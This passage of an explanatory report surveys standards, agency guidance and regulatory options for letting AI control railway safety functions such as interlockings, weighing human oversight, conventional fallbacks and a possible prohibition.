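The agencies accept some AI near the equipment. Some industrial controllers already run small trained models that detect anomalies or help keep a process in a known safe state. The agencies expect language models to work mostly in business networks, perhaps with data copied from the control system. They prefer designs in which the control system sends data out and the AI has no permanent way in. An AI connected like this could warn a signaller about an intruder but could not move points.

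Where AI does control equipment, the agencies give three main pieces of advice:

- Limit its active control unless a person is involved in the decisions.
- Set thresholds at which the system returns to conventional automation or manual control.
- Plan in advance how to bypass or replace the AI if it fails or someone attacks it.

Keeping a person involved, as advised, slows the response to a fast attack. If a signaller needed 30 seconds to understand and approve a command, a train at 120 kilometres an hour would travel a kilometre in that time. The agencies warn that an AI in active control can make a problem worse before operators notice it. But a railway does not need AI to act within those 30 seconds if conventional equipment can stop the train.

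The second piece of advice would be hard to reconcile with direct command. If an AI had replaced the interlocking, the railway would have no conventional system to return to. If the interlocking remained but the AI could bypass it, the railway would need a conventional check, separate from the AI, to decide when to restore the interlocking's control.

The guidance is voluntary and creates no legal obligations. The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards mostly concern ordinary office and business systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for critical infrastructure.

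### General standards and aviation

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers functional safety and AI in all industries. It describes risks and methods for three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. Railway examples could be an AI that replaces the interlocking, an AI that sends requests to a conventional interlocking, and an AI that helps write the interlocking's program.

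TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements for a supplier to meet. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to include requirements. Assessors could then check AI against them, but a railway would still need to show that they were strict enough for SIL 4.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority it has. At level 1, it assists a person, for example by suggesting a route. At level 2, it works with a person and may carry out decisions, but the person can monitor and override it. At level 3, it acts with little or no human supervision. EASA's 2024 guidance covered only levels 1 and 2. An AI that commanded trains without waiting for a person would correspond to level 3.

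These levels describe the relationship between the AI and people, not whether other equipment can block its commands. An AI that requests railway routes without supervision could rank high on this scale even if other equipment prevents it from setting a conflicting route. A level 2 system could be more dangerous for a railway if it had no such protection and depended entirely on a person noticing its mistakes.

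### Whether AI may act without a conventional check

| Rules or guidance | Status | May AI perform a safety function without a conventional check? |
|---|---|---|
| EN 50716 (CENELEC) | Current European standard | Not recommended from SIL 1 to SIL 4, but possible if the assessor accepts the reasons |
| Action plan (ORR) | British regulator's policy | No special rule. The railway must show that the risk is acceptable |
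| EU AI Act | Law, but it reaches railways through their own rules | No ban. High-risk AI needs human oversight |
| Agencies' guidance (CISA) | Voluntary | Language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. Other AI needs a non-AI fallback |
| TR 5469 (ISO/IEC) | Technical report without requirements | Describes designs with and without one |
| EASA's AI levels | Guidance for levels 1 and 2 as of 2024 | Does not cover AI acting without human supervision |

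None of these rules requires a conventional check in every case, but they also give developers no accepted way to show that an AI is safe without one. For now, the lack of such a method is a bigger obstacle to direct command than any legal ban.

### Technology-neutral rules or a prohibition

The case for technology-neutral rules is that passengers need the same protection whatever kind of program controls the points. If the limit is 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, a neural network and a conventional program should both have to meet it. A rule written for today's AI could also become outdated. Milburn and Erskine argued in 2019 that safety standards needed to catch up with the technology, and the advice against using AI at SIL 2 and above has not changed since.

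Australia's rail safety regulator has accepted new automation without waiting for special rules. The mining company Rio Tinto satisfied the regulator that it could run driverless iron ore trains through remote parts of Western Australia. This sets a precedent for driverless operation but doesn't cover AI in charge of an interlocking, and the remote setting made the task easier.

Milburn and Erskine expected railways to gather evidence for AI through long trials in extreme conditions, with a driver on board at first. The driver would have to be able to correct the AI's mistakes in time. Such trials could support the lower SILs, though hardly SIL 4.

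A ban on AI would also need a good definition of AI. In the agencies' guidance, CISA counts some systems that do not learn as AI, such as certain conventional safety systems and ladder logic, a common way of programming industrial controllers. A ban that used this definition could outlaw equipment that has protected people for decades. A narrower ban on machine learning would still treat a language model with a trillion parameters the same as a tiny network whose every case engineers can check, like the version of ACAS Xu with rounded inputs.

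The case for prohibition is that a neutral rule works only if assessors can tell good evidence from bad. CENELEC was not confident that anyone could yet verify trained software properly. Under a neutral rule, each assessor has to decide alone whether a supplier's new method is good enough, perhaps under pressure from a late and expensive project. Even a sound warning may be ignored, as the assessor's was before the Tsuen Wan collision. A prohibition would be easier to enforce, because an inspector would only have to check whether anything could block the AI's commands.

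A ban could lead to deaths if it kept out of use an AI that had proved safer than staff, for example at moving trains under degraded working. Lawmakers could allow for this by exempting such cases or reviewing the ban every few years.

Regulators could also prohibit any program, whatever its technology, from moving points, clearing signals or releasing brakes unless engineers have specified and verified its behaviour or separate certified equipment can refuse its commands. An ordinary interlocking would meet the first condition, and a small neural network might too if engineers could check every case. A language model could meet only the second, so it could request routes but not force them. The rule would not need to define AI, and it would also cover badly specified conventional programs.
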